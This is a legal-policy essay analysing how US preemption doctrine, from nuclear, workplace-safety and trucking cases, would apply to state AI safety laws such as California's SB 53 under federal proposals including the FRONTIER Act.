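California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until there was an adequate way to dispose of their spent fuel. Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility, argued that the federal Atomic Energy Act preempted the moratorium. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for California in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983).

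The state's purpose mattered because the Atomic Energy Act preserves states' power to regulate nuclear activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". The Court also said that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety. Under field preemption, states cannot legislate on a subject that Congress has taken over entirely, even with rules that are consistent with the federal ones.

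A moratorium adopted out of fear of radiation would therefore probably have been struck down. California said its concern was economic. A plant with nowhere to send its spent fuel may run out of storage and have to shut down, which makes nuclear power a risky investment for the utility and its customers. The Court accepted this explanation and declined to look for another motive, partly because legislators may vote for the same bill for different reasons.

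According to an analysis in The Regulatory Review, California's moratorium survived only because the state had offered a reason unrelated to radiation. Spent fuel is both dangerous and expensive to store, so California could truthfully emphasize the expense. If the analysis is right, another state could have passed the same law and lost in court because its legislators had cited the risk of meltdowns.

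### A second purpose in Illinois

Illinois also relied on a purpose outside the federal field, but lost. In 1988 it passed two laws requiring licenses for crane operators and laborers at certain hazardous waste sites. Applicants needed at least 40 hours of training and had to pass a written exam. Crane operators also needed 4,000 hours of experience (500 eight-hour days), while federal rules required three days in the field.

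The Illinois laws were formally acts "in relation to environmental protection", and their stated purpose was to protect both workers and the public. An association of waste companies argued that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act preempted the laws. The trial judge mostly sided with the state, reasoning that more experienced crane operators have fewer accidents, which also makes the neighbors safer.

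In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against Illinois. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a state requirement counts as a workplace safety standard if it "directly, substantially, and specifically" regulates workplace safety, even if it also does something else. A state can't enforce such a standard on an issue that a federal standard already covers unless the labor secretary has approved the state's plan. O'Connor agreed with the appeals court that states could otherwise avoid the federal act just by claiming another purpose.

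The Court exempted generally applicable laws, such as those on traffic and fire safety. A fire code may save many workers' lives, but it protects them as members of the public and doesn't single out workplaces. The justices left the lower courts to decide which parts of the two licensing laws were invalid.

Under *Gade*, a state's declared purpose still matters, but it mostly counts against the state. O'Connor wrote that federal law would clearly preempt a state law that openly aimed to regulate job safety where a federal standard covered the same subject. Federal law also preempts a state law that has the same effect, even if the state declares a different aim.

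The four dissenters, led by Justice David Souter, thought Congress had not clearly displaced state safety rules that employers could follow along with the federal ones. An employer could follow both in Illinois by hiring only crane operators with 500 days of experience. The dissenters didn't argue that the licensing laws were really about the environment, so the justices mainly disagreed about how much state safety law Congress had displaced.

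*Gade* and the nuclear case can be reconciled because the wording of each federal statute largely determined which question the Court asked. The Atomic Energy Act preserved state laws according to their purposes, whereas the workplace act defined a safety standard by what it required employers to do.

### Virginia's uranium ban

In the late 1970s, prospectors found the country's largest uranium deposit under Coles Hill, Virginia. The state soon banned uranium mining. Decades later a company that wanted to mine the deposit sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the ban.

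After miners extract uranium ore, a mill crushes it and separates the uranium, leaving radioactive waste called tailings. The federal government regulates the radiation hazards of milling and tailings, but it doesn't regulate mining on private land. The company said Virginia had banned mining because it was worried about milling and tailings, whose radiation hazards the state had no power to regulate. Virginia accepted this account of its motives for its motion to dismiss the case, without admitting it was true. The justices therefore had to decide whether a forbidden motive could invalidate a law on an activity that the state was otherwise free to regulate.

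In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), six Supreme Court justices upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining but split evenly on the reasoning. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that field preemption generally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it".

Gorsuch's reasons, set out in his Supreme Court opinion, were largely practical. He warned that judging laws by motive would encourage legislators to hide their reasons and could force governors and legislators to testify about what they had been thinking. He also warned that courts might uphold a law in one state and strike down an identical law in another. And he asked what percentage of a legislature would need to have the forbidden motive before a court could attribute it to the whole body.

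Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, agreed that the ban was valid because Congress had left private mining unregulated. She thought Gorsuch's criticism of inquiries into motive went further than the case required. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented with Justices Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito. He argued that the Atomic Energy Act prohibits state laws that have both the purpose and the effect of regulating a preempted field, so Virginia couldn't use a mining ban to control milling and tailings indirectly.

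*Virginia Uranium* only weakly supports a rule that motive never matters, because only three justices endorsed Gorsuch's general argument against examining motive. Even Gorsuch accepted that the Atomic Energy Act allows courts to examine a state's purpose when the state regulates an activity the act covers, such as building a nuclear plant. SCOTUSblog predicted more disputes over legislative purpose as the Court's membership changed.

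The six justices in the majority did agree, more narrowly, that a state can restrict an activity Congress has left to the states, even if doing so prevents a later activity that the federal government regulates. This could matter for AI if Congress took over the safety of frontier models but left land use to the states, and a state then banned new data centers because it feared what companies would train in them. Like Virginia's ban, this one would prevent the federally regulated activity by stopping something that has to happen first.

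A court following Gorsuch's or Ginsburg's reasoning wouldn't have to find out why legislators had passed the ban, but a court following Roberts's would. A ban that applied only to buildings where companies train models using more than 10^26 operations would be riskier for the state, because it would single out the federally regulated activity.

### Statutes that exempt safety rules

States sometimes want courts to find that their laws are about safety. Federal law prevents states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking companies, but it doesn't restrict a state's "safety regulatory authority" over motor vehicles. A trucking rule that federal law would otherwise block can therefore be valid if it is a safety rule.

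In *Columbus v. Ours Garage & Wrecker Service, Inc.* (2002), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that cities can use this exception as well as states, provided the state has delegated its authority to them. The Court added that local rules on tow trucks' prices, routes or services are not exempt unless they are "genuinely responsive to safety concerns". The Eleventh Circuit quoted this limit in a later towing case.

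Several federal appeals courts have turned this phrase into a two-part test. They ask whether legitimate safety concerns motivated the rule, and whether the rule is logically connected to safety. One of these courts is the Ninth Circuit, which would hear an appeal in a federal case about SB 53.

The Tenth Circuit's *Colorado Motor Carriers Association v. Town of Vail* (2025) shows how the test works. The town had closed its pedestrian malls to most vehicles. In 2023 it removed an exemption for companies that made frequent deliveries, such as FedEx and UPS. Their drivers had to deliver on foot or hand packages to a town-approved contractor that used small motorized carts.

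A trucking association sued Vail and pointed out that town officials had often spoken of improving the "guest experience" and had sometimes not mentioned safety at all. The police chief testified that by "guest experience" he meant pedestrians being safe and feeling safe. The court accepted that safety was one of the town's genuine concerns. Vail probably also cared about how its malls looked, but having other goals didn't disqualify the ordinance.

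On the second question, the court noted that a delivery truck had sideswiped a pedestrian, there had been other close calls, and trucks had blocked emergency vehicles. Vail didn't have to produce injury statistics or prove that it had chosen the best solution. Because the court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, it held only that the ordinance likely qualified for the exception.

Judge Gregory Phillips dissented because he thought the ordinance sorted trucks by owner rather than by danger. Its text would have let the town's contractor drive the same large truck that FedEx could not. The contractor had agreed to use small carts, but only in a contract that Vail could change at any time.

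Courts are less deferential when safety looks like an excuse. In *Loyal Tire v. Town of Woodbury* (available on FindLaw), the Second Circuit struck down a New York town's towing law because it was not genuinely responsive to safety concerns. The Tenth Circuit later noted that the evidence for one of Woodbury's safety justifications was thin and emerged only after the fact, while extensive evidence showed that the town wanted to discriminate against certain companies. It also cited a First Circuit ruling against Puerto Rico, whose duties on carriers were meant to stop tax evasion and had nothing to do with vehicle safety.

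The most recent ruling on the exception is the Supreme Court's May 14, 2026 decision in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*. A truck traveling through Illinois hit Shawn Montgomery's tractor-trailer and permanently injured him. He sued the driver, the trucking company and C.H. Robinson, the broker that had arranged the shipment. He argued that the broker was negligent to hire the trucking company. Courthouse News' *Trucker gets Supreme Court support for injury suit against freight broker* reports that the company had only nine trucks, yet had been in three reported crashes in the three months before the accident.

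Two lower courts held that federal law preempted the claim against the broker. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the law's safety exception allowed the claim. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cautioned that the exception covers only claims about motor vehicle safety. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, wrote separately that the case was "close", according to Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026).

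*Montgomery* matters for classification because the claim rested on general negligence law, which no legislature had passed as a trucking safety bill, and because the broker wasn't driving the truck. If Congress wrote a similar exception for AI, someone injured by a model might be able to use it in an ordinary negligence suit, perhaps even against a company that had only chosen or supplied the model. That would depend on how closely Congress followed the trucking statute.

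### SB 53 if Congress took over frontier safety

If Congress made a federal agency the only regulator of frontier model safety but, as in the nuclear statute, let states regulate these models for other purposes, SB 53's main duties would probably be invalid under all three approaches.

A court that asked about purpose would start with SB 53's findings, which discuss serious risks from the most advanced systems. California could reply that the act's official title is about transparency, and that people deserve to know about the products they use. That would explain why a developer must publish a model's languages and intended uses, but not why a large developer must send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, since the public can't obtain those summaries. California's economic argument in the nuclear case was stronger because it could explain the whole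 moratorium.

Under *Gade*, the transparency argument would fail even if made sincerely. A law regulates frontier safety directly, substantially and specifically if it requires a company to assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon and to follow its own plan for preventing this. The requirement to publish basic facts in a transparency report might survive, because facts such as the supported languages have little to do with safety.

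A judge following Gorsuch would compare the activities that the two laws cover. SB 53 regulates how frontier developers manage dangerous models, an activity the federal agency would now control, so the judge would not need to examine anyone's motives. But if Congress had copied the nuclear statute's reference to purpose, Gorsuch's reasoning would allow the court to consider purpose as well.

Illinois's SB 315 has no findings, so a challenger might have to quote its sponsors to establish its purpose. Under *Gade* or Gorsuch's approach, the bill's audit and incident-reporting duties would be enough.

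Other parts of SB 53 would have a better chance of surviving preemption. CalCompute imposes no safety duties on developers. The whistleblower protections could draw on *English v. General Electric* (1990), which the Supreme Court discussed in *Gade*. In *English*, the Court let a nuclear fuel plant employee sue her employer under state law because her claim had no "direct and substantial effect" on the federal scheme. California's protections are more vulnerable than her claim was because they specifically concern catastrophic risk from AI.

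Even if federal law stopped states from setting safety rules for frontier developers, state courts might still be able to award damages to people harmed by those developers' models. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, decided a year after the California nuclear case, the Court held that the Atomic Energy Act didn't preempt state-law remedies for radiation injuries.

### SB 53 if Congress spared state safety laws

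If Congress barred states from regulating AI developers but, as in the trucking statute, preserved their authority over AI safety, the findings that hurt SB 53 under a federal takeover would help it.

California could easily show that legitimate safety concerns motivated the act. It would also have a good argument that the act is logically connected to safety, because a company that has to test for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents is more likely to notice a problem early.

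A developer might cite Bullock's criticism that companies can satisfy SB 53 with vague frameworks to argue that such a weak law can't be genuinely responsive to safety. The trucking cases weigh against this argument. As the Tenth Circuit noted, the Ninth Circuit has said that the exception concerns what legislators intended, not how effective their law is.

The revenue threshold would give a developer a better argument, similar to the one in Phillips's dissent in the Vail case. Among companies that train identical models, only those with revenue above $500 million must publish a catastrophic-risk framework, and the legislature chose that figure to address opposition to the bill.

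California could answer that the majority let Vail deal with one part of a problem at a time. The town still allowed garbage trucks and buses in its malls because excluding them would have been too costly. Exempting smaller developers from some duties is a similar compromise between safety and cost. SB 53 would probably qualify for the exception, though Phillips's reasoning shows how a judge could disagree.

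The table gives the likely results for four measures under each of these imagined statutes, assuming both refer to "AI safety" without defining it.

| Measure | If only the federal government may regulate AI safety | If states may not regulate AI except for safety |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duties on developers | Probably invalid | Probably valid |
| SB 243's suicide and self-harm protocol | Invalid if "safety" includes harm to individual users | Valid if "safety" includes harm to individual users |
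| Colorado's 2024 act | Probably valid, since its main concern was discrimination | Probably invalid, for the same reason |
| CalCompute | Valid; it doesn't regulate developers | Valid; it doesn't regulate developers |

The results for SB 53 and Colorado's act reverse between the two columns. Calling a law a safety law can therefore protect it from preemption or cause it to be preempted, depending on what Congress has written. This gives officials an incentive to describe their laws in whichever way helps them survive. California emphasized economics when federal law controlled nuclear safety, and Vail's police chief had reason to connect a good guest experience with safety.

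The result for SB 243 depends on whether a judge uses the broad or the narrow sense of AI safety. The trucking cases support the broad sense, since the Vail court counted a single sideswiped pedestrian as evidence of a safety problem and didn't require mass casualties. A judge who read "AI safety" the same way would include a chatbot that encourages one teenager to commit suicide. Congress would probably have to use words such as "frontier" or "catastrophic" to get the narrow sense.

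A judge might also read "safety" differently in the two statutes. Souter's dissent in *Gade* relied on a presumption that Congress doesn't intend to displace states' traditional powers unless it makes that clear. A judge who applied this presumption could read "safety" narrowly where it takes power from states and broadly where it preserves their power, so SB 243 would survive under both statutes. But this argument may be weaker now than in 1992. The trucking association in the Vail case argued that the Supreme Court had since rejected such a presumption, and the Tenth Circuit ruled against the association without disputing that point.

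### The suits over Colorado's act

The May 2026 rewrite repealed the requirements that both suits challenged, and courts generally don't decide whether a state may enforce repealed requirements. A challenge to the new law, which mainly requires notices, would be a different case.

The suits therefore produced no ruling on whether a law against algorithmic discrimination is a safety law. A court might not have needed to decide this. Congress had neither reserved AI safety regulation for the federal government nor exempted state safety laws from a broader ban on state AI laws, so finding that Colorado's act was about safety wouldn't by itself have settled whether federal law preempted it.

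The Federal Trade Commission's later theory that laws like Colorado's conflict with federal regulation would face a more basic problem, because neither a commission's policy statement nor an executive order is a substitute for a statute. In *Virginia Uranium*, Gorsuch wrote that a federal law can override a state's only if it passed both houses of Congress and went to the president, as the Constitution requires. Binding agency regulations can also preempt state law when Congress has authorized them.

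Gorsuch wrote for only three justices, and Ginsburg saw no need to question the broader doctrine that a state law may not obstruct the purposes of a federal one. But she rejected the company's claim that Virginia had upset a balance Congress struck between nuclear power and safety, because federal law set no such balance for private uranium mining. To use this argument against a state AI law, the commission would have to identify a balance struck in an existing statute and upset by the state law.

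## How federal preemption proposals separate safety laws from other AI laws

Congress could pass a statute to settle the questions that the lawsuits over Colorado's act left open, but it would first have to describe the state laws it wanted to displace. Since 2025, federal officials and members of Congress have written six such descriptions, each of which a lawyer could use to test SB 53 or SB 243. Most select state laws by how much those laws burden AI companies or by whether they regulate model development. Only section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, selects laws mainly by whether they concern catastrophic risk, which is close to the narrow sense of AI safety.

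### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models and systems. It made an exception for laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to deploy. No other federal proposal comes so close to a test of what a law is primarily about, but the bill had no matching exception for safety laws.

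Montana's Right to Compute Act would have had a good claim to the exception, because most of it limits government restrictions on computing. Its requirement to write a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure would have been harder to defend. A judge who weighed the act as a whole might have let that requirement stand, but one who assessed each provision separately would probably have blocked it.

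The moratorium made an exception for laws whose primary purpose and effect were to ease AI deployment. A state defending a law like SB 53 could have argued that safety rules ease deployment by giving customers a reason to trust AI, but the argument would probably have failed because easing deployment also had to be the law's primary purpose. Bullock describes the moratorium as preempting every state AI law that wasn't generally applicable and replacing them with "essentially nothing". The moratorium would have treated frontier safety laws and hiring laws alike. The Senate dropped it that July, so no court had to interpret the exception.

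### "Onerous" laws and the executive order

*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that President Trump declared that November that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. Executive Order 14365 followed on December 11. It set up the task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, Broadband Breakfast reports. According to the Los Angeles Times, the task force is to challenge laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department is to list the laws it considers problematic.

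These words set a test based on how burdensome a law is, whatever its subject. A frontier AI law that requires yearly audits could be more onerous than a hiring law that requires only a notice, but less onerous than a hiring law that requires every employer to test its software. Showing that a law is about safety therefore does not help a state under this test.

The order makes exceptions for child safety, computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI, but these apply to the legislation it asks White House advisers to draft and don't limit the task force. According to the Los Angeles Times, the White House also said it wouldn't target state laws meant to prevent fraud or to protect consumers and children. The Justice Department still sued over Colorado's 2024 act, which was a consumer-protection law on almost any reading.

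The White House also opposed a mixed bill despite its child protection plan. On February 12, 2026, it told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable", Broadband Breakfast reports.

### The White House framework and the trade commission's theory

The legislative framework that the White House published on March 20, 2026 has a clearer dividing line. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Under the framework, states also shouldn't unduly burden lawful uses of AI or penalize developers when other people use their models to break the law.

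SB 53 would be preempted under this test because it regulates how companies develop and manage their models. The rule on other people's crimes would affect it less. If a terrorist built a weapon with a model's help, California could fine the developer for hiding the risk or ignoring its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't make the developer liable for the terrorist's act.

The framework recommends that Congress not preempt generally applicable child-protection laws, including those on sexual abuse material made with AI. This exception may not protect a law on companion chatbots, such as California's SB 243. A developer could argue that such a law isn't generally applicable because it singles out one kind of AI product, whereas a ban on possessing abuse material applies to everyone. SB 243 would need a broader exception to be safe from preemption.

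In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its proposed statement, which would test whether a state law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The December order had asked the commission to address state laws that force changes to a model's truthful outputs, because such laws could require companies to deceive their customers. That theory seems a poor fit for SB 53, which doesn't tell a developer to change any output. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk is also easy to reconcile with a federal ban on deception. A law against discriminatory results is more vulnerable to the argument.

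### Laws "specifically regulating" development

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It was the first of these proposals to pair preemption with detailed federal rules for frontier developers. It would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. States would have kept their generally applicable laws and their power to regulate what happens after a model is deployed.

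The draft's definition of development, which Bullock quotes, covers a developer's acts before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning a model, and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release. The definition doesn't mention catastrophe, so a state law on the copyright status of training data could fall under it as easily as one on biological weapons.

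Readers of the draft disagreed about which state laws it would preempt. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it "could" preempt several laws on developers, including the three frontier laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but preempt others, including AB 2013 and part of California's SB 942, which requires watermarks on some AI-generated media.

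Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish safety laws from other AI laws. The same wording would have stopped California from enforcing both SB 53 and AB 2013. The draft would have replaced SB 53 with similar federal duties for frontier developers, but smaller developers would have had no federal duty to describe their training data. Trahan's office defended this by saying that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so startups and open-source developers have to comply too.

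Bullock doubts that a court would read the draft as displacing only the three frontier laws and later ones like them, as some commentators did. No existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so he compares it with phrases that courts have interpreted. It is narrower than "relating to", which can cover any law with a connection to the federal subject. He thinks it is broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal spam email law, which displaces a state law only if the state law regulates the federal subject on its face.

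Bullock expects courts to ask how a state law works in practice, as they have with comparable wording in other statutes. His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from animals that couldn't walk. (Bullock incorrectly says the ban covered meat from inhumanely raised pigs.) The Court held that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, and that allowing it would let states impose any rule on slaughterhouses by calling it a rule about sales.

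Under this approach, whether a chatbot law survives would depend on how a company can comply with it. Suppose one state requires a chatbot to show a crisis line's number when a user mentions suicide. The company can comply by adding a filter to the finished product, so the law would probably survive. Suppose a second state forbids chatbots from forming emotional bonds with children, and the company can comply only by retraining the model. That law would regulate development in practice, although it mentions only the product. Bullock puts laws like Idaho's on conversational AI in this uncertain group.

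He is more confident that the draft would have preempted AB 2013, Colorado's 2026 replacement law, and a Texas law that bans developing AI systems for certain purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material. He argues by analogy because the phrase is new, and he accepts that the exception for activities after deployment would protect some laws. If he is right, "specifically regulating the development" would have been a poor test for AI safety laws, because it would have covered laws on training data and abuse material as well as the frontier laws.

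### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier parts of the draft and narrowing its preemption, according to one of Trahan's press releases at Capitol Releases. They introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Section 9 of the bill, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, bars states and cities from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

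- Risk transparency covers a developer's disclosures about how it manages catastrophic risks, how it tests for them and what it finds. It also covers disclosures about a model's characteristics, training or deployment, if they relate to catastrophic risks.
- Third-party auditing covers outside assessments of how a developer handles catastrophic risks or complies with rules on them. It extends to rules that make a developer obtain a certification, or hand over model weights or training data for an assessment.
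- Incident reporting covers reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, such as stolen weights, loss of control or the failure of a safety measure. It also covers other events that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm.

These areas combine the harm test with the duties test. A state law falls within the first two only if it concerns catastrophic risk and imposes a particular kind of duty. The areas do not directly depend on the compute threshold, because section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except a company that only deploys one.

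The savings clause then preserves four kinds of state law:

- generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers;
- rules on the use or deployment of AI by deployers and users, including consumer, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy law, as long as they put no substantive obligations on developers about building, evaluating or releasing models;
- laws specifically about protecting minors from harm caused by the use of AI systems, including rules on self-harm content, age checks and parental controls;
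- rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

The exception for minors has no condition about developers, unlike the one for deployers and users. A state could therefore require the developer itself to make a model safer for children.

The table applies section 9 to several state provisions, on the assumption that the word "new" doesn't spare laws already enacted.

| Provision | Does it fall within one of the three areas? | Does an exception apply? | Likely result |
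|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments | Yes, risk transparency | No | Displaced |
| SB 53: report critical safety incidents | Yes, incident reporting | No | Displaced |
| SB 53: follow the published framework | Arguably not | No | Unclear |
| SB 53: whistleblower protections and CalCompute | No | Not needed | Survive |
| SB 315: annual audit | Yes, third-party auditing | No | Displaced |
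| HB 286: child protection plan | Partly, through its incident reports | Yes, minors | Would survive |
| SB 243: suicide and self-harm protocol | Probably not | Partly, minors | Probably survives |
| AB 2013: training data documentation | Probably not | Probably not | Probably survives |
| Negligence claim against a developer | Possibly | Yes, generally applicable law | Probably survives |

It is unclear whether the clause preempts SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, because that duty is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. California could argue that it may still penalize a developer for ignoring its framework, even if the state can no longer make the developer publish one. A court might reply that the two duties belong to one scheme, so both are preempted. The sponsors would certainly want that answer, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from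 Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at.

SB 243 protects users of all ages, so the exception for minors covers only part of it. Most of the rest should survive because encouraging a lonely adult to self-harm isn't a catastrophic risk under the federal bill. SB 243's annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention is more vulnerable. Section 9 of the federal bill covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples include failed safety measures, whether or not they cause mass harm. A company that trains its own chatbot could argue that the annual report falls into this category. That argument isn't strong, because a referral to a crisis line shows a safety measure working.

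AB 2013 is much more likely to survive preemption than it was under the June draft. A disclosure about training data now falls within the risk transparency area only if it relates to catastrophic risks, and AB 2013 requires the same documentation whatever the data contains.

Suppose a model helps someone release a chemical weapon that injures 60 people, and the victims sue the developer for negligently ignoring its own test results. Negligence law applies to everyone, so the first exception should protect the claim, but the developer might object that a verdict would create a new duty to disclose test results. According to the office's summary, the June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies such as product liability claims. Section 9 doesn't mention these remedies, and naming them would remove the doubt about whether such claims are protected.

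The victims would be much less likely to win a claim against the licensed outside body (IVO) that had assessed the model. Another section makes these bodies immune from claims over catastrophic risks that materialize, except for a federal claim of willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The savings clause wouldn't help the victims, because it limits only section 9.

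### Gaps at the edges of section 9

As worded, section 9 would stop California from requiring a developer to publish a safety plan. It wouldn't stop the state from banning the release of a dangerous model, because such a ban, like those in SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE Act, is not a disclosure, an audit or a report.

The sponsors can't have wanted that result, but it follows from their method. According to the summary, section 9 "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". To challenge a state ban, a developer would have to rely on implied preemption instead. It could argue that the ban obstructs the bill's system of federal emergency orders or its standard for whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The emergency orders are the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the bill doesn't extend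 that rule to states.

Smaller models raise the opposite problem. Suppose California passes the further law that SB 53's findings anticipate and requires the makers of small but dangerous models to publish safety plans. The FRONTIER Act would put no duties on these companies, because they would fall below its compute threshold. Section 9 might still block the state law, because that section's definition of a developer has no threshold.

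California's best answer would be that the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one arising from a frontier developer's frontier model. A plan for a smaller model would then fall outside the transparency area, even if the model could kill many people. The developer would point out that section 9 refers to risks from "an AI model", not a frontier model. If the developer won, neither California nor the federal government could require the plan. California would be in a weaker position on incident reports, because the bill ties that area less clearly to its definition of catastrophic risk.

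The federal definition of catastrophic risk also covers more causes than the state laws do, adding help with a "cyber weapon" to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a gang directs a model at every step of an attack on a power grid, the attack is probably outside SB 53, but the risk of a developer enabling it could count as catastrophic under the federal bill. The bill would probably also preempt a future state law requiring disclosures about that risk.

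### What counts as a "new" obligation

Section 9 bars "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". The simplest reading is that an obligation is new if a state enacts it after the federal bill becomes law. Under that reading, all three frontier laws would survive, and Section 9 could only stop states from passing more.

Even under this reading, it may be unclear whether a state obligation is new. Suppose Congress passed the bill on June 1, 2027. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, but no company has to obtain an audit until January 1, 2028. A developer could argue that the obligation was new because it hadn't started, and Illinois could reply that the law had already been enacted. If Illinois later cut its reporting deadline from 72 hours to 48, the shorter deadline would presumably be new, and the 72-hour deadline might remain in force.

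A second possibility is that "new" means additional to the federal duties. The bill would require every large frontier developer to have an annual compliance audit, so the Illinois audit would add little for a company that the federal rule covers. But the company described earlier, which earns $2 billion a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years, is below the federal "large" tier and would have no federal audit. Illinois's requirement would therefore be new for that company but not for its bigger competitors. On this reading, state audits would survive only where they duplicated federal ones, which Congress seems unlikely to want.

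The sponsors seem to use "new" for any obligation that a state creates specifically for AI developers, whenever it does so. That reading would fit the summary from one sponsor's office, which names three laws enacted before the bill was introduced. It would also fit the bill's ban on enforcing such requirements as well as adopting them. But the summary isn't part of the statute, so a judge who relies mainly on the text may give it little weight. "New" is also an odd word for a California law that has been in force since January 2026. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by deleting the word or adding a date.

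### Uniform rules and the objection to a ceiling

Supporters of preemption argue that AI companies offer the same models everywhere, so one set of rules should govern them. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that prevents "a patchwork of state regulations". The White House also cites national security and competition with China. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told a Washington panel on December 1 that differing rules burden smaller businesses most and that some may withdraw from strict states.

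Schruers's main example was a conflict between some online safety laws, which make companies verify users' ages, and other rules that restrict the personal information companies may collect or keep. Section 9 wouldn't resolve this conflict, because it leaves age verification to the states. The three frontier laws it would displace are already nearly identical, so the case for uniform frontier safety rules depends mostly on laws that states haven't passed yet.

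Opponents worry about the same future laws. Roll Call reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, objected to the June draft because it would turn what states had built as a floor into "a federal ceiling". Bullock thought losing the state laws that would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029 was worse than losing existing ones. In a letter opposing the three-year freeze, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize" the freeze in court.

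Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind HB 286, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith's report attributes the three-year term to the FRONTIER Act, but that term comes from the June draft. Section 9 of the act as introduced has no end date, which strengthens Fiefia's complaint.

Section 9 also has no delayed start. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, states would have to stop enforcing the displaced duties at once, but large frontier developers wouldn't have to publish a federal framework until March 1, 2028. For that year, a developer might have no enforceable duty to publish one. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, was similarly concerned that Congress might displace state laws before the federal replacements are ready, according to another of Trahan's releases at Capitol Releases. Congress could close this gap by making section 9 take effect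 when the federal duties do.

Narrowing the clause won support. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Knowledge, a consumer group, among those that objected to the June draft, but the group later backed the FRONTIER Act. Bullock had judged the draft worse than nothing because of its preemption. He called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted changes. He had argued earlier that it would be reasonable to trade state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports for federal rules on the same subjects.

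States would also keep a role in enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. They would be enforcing Congress's rules, though, and couldn't add duties of their own.

EPIC objects less broadly to a federal statute than to preemption by the president or the FTC. Its director, Alan Butler, told the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules as they ordinarily do, without a clause that displaces a whole category of laws.

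### Deciding which law is "more protective"

On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" in a new summary of the bill. This would preempt state laws weaker than the federal act but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reports that she hasn't released the full text. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

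A federal floor would make classification by subject less important. Once a state law fell within an area the federal act covers, the dispute would be about its strength. But one law can be stronger than another for some companies and weaker for others, as the revenue and spending thresholds show.

Suppose a second company has earned $200 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years, and both it and the $2 billion company described earlier have trained a model above the compute threshold. Illinois requires an audit of the $2 billion company but not the second one. The FRONTIER Act, with the thresholds it had when introduced, would do the reverse, so neither law is more protective overall.

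Whether a state law survives could depend on whether a judge compares whole laws or single provisions. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 48 hours but no audits, while the federal act allows ten days and requires annual audits. If the judge compares whole laws, the state law looks weaker and might be preempted entirely. If the judge compares provisions, the 48-hour deadline stands. Comparing provisions would preserve more protection, but developers would have to follow the strictest rule on each point from any state, which is the patchwork that Obernolte wants to prevent.

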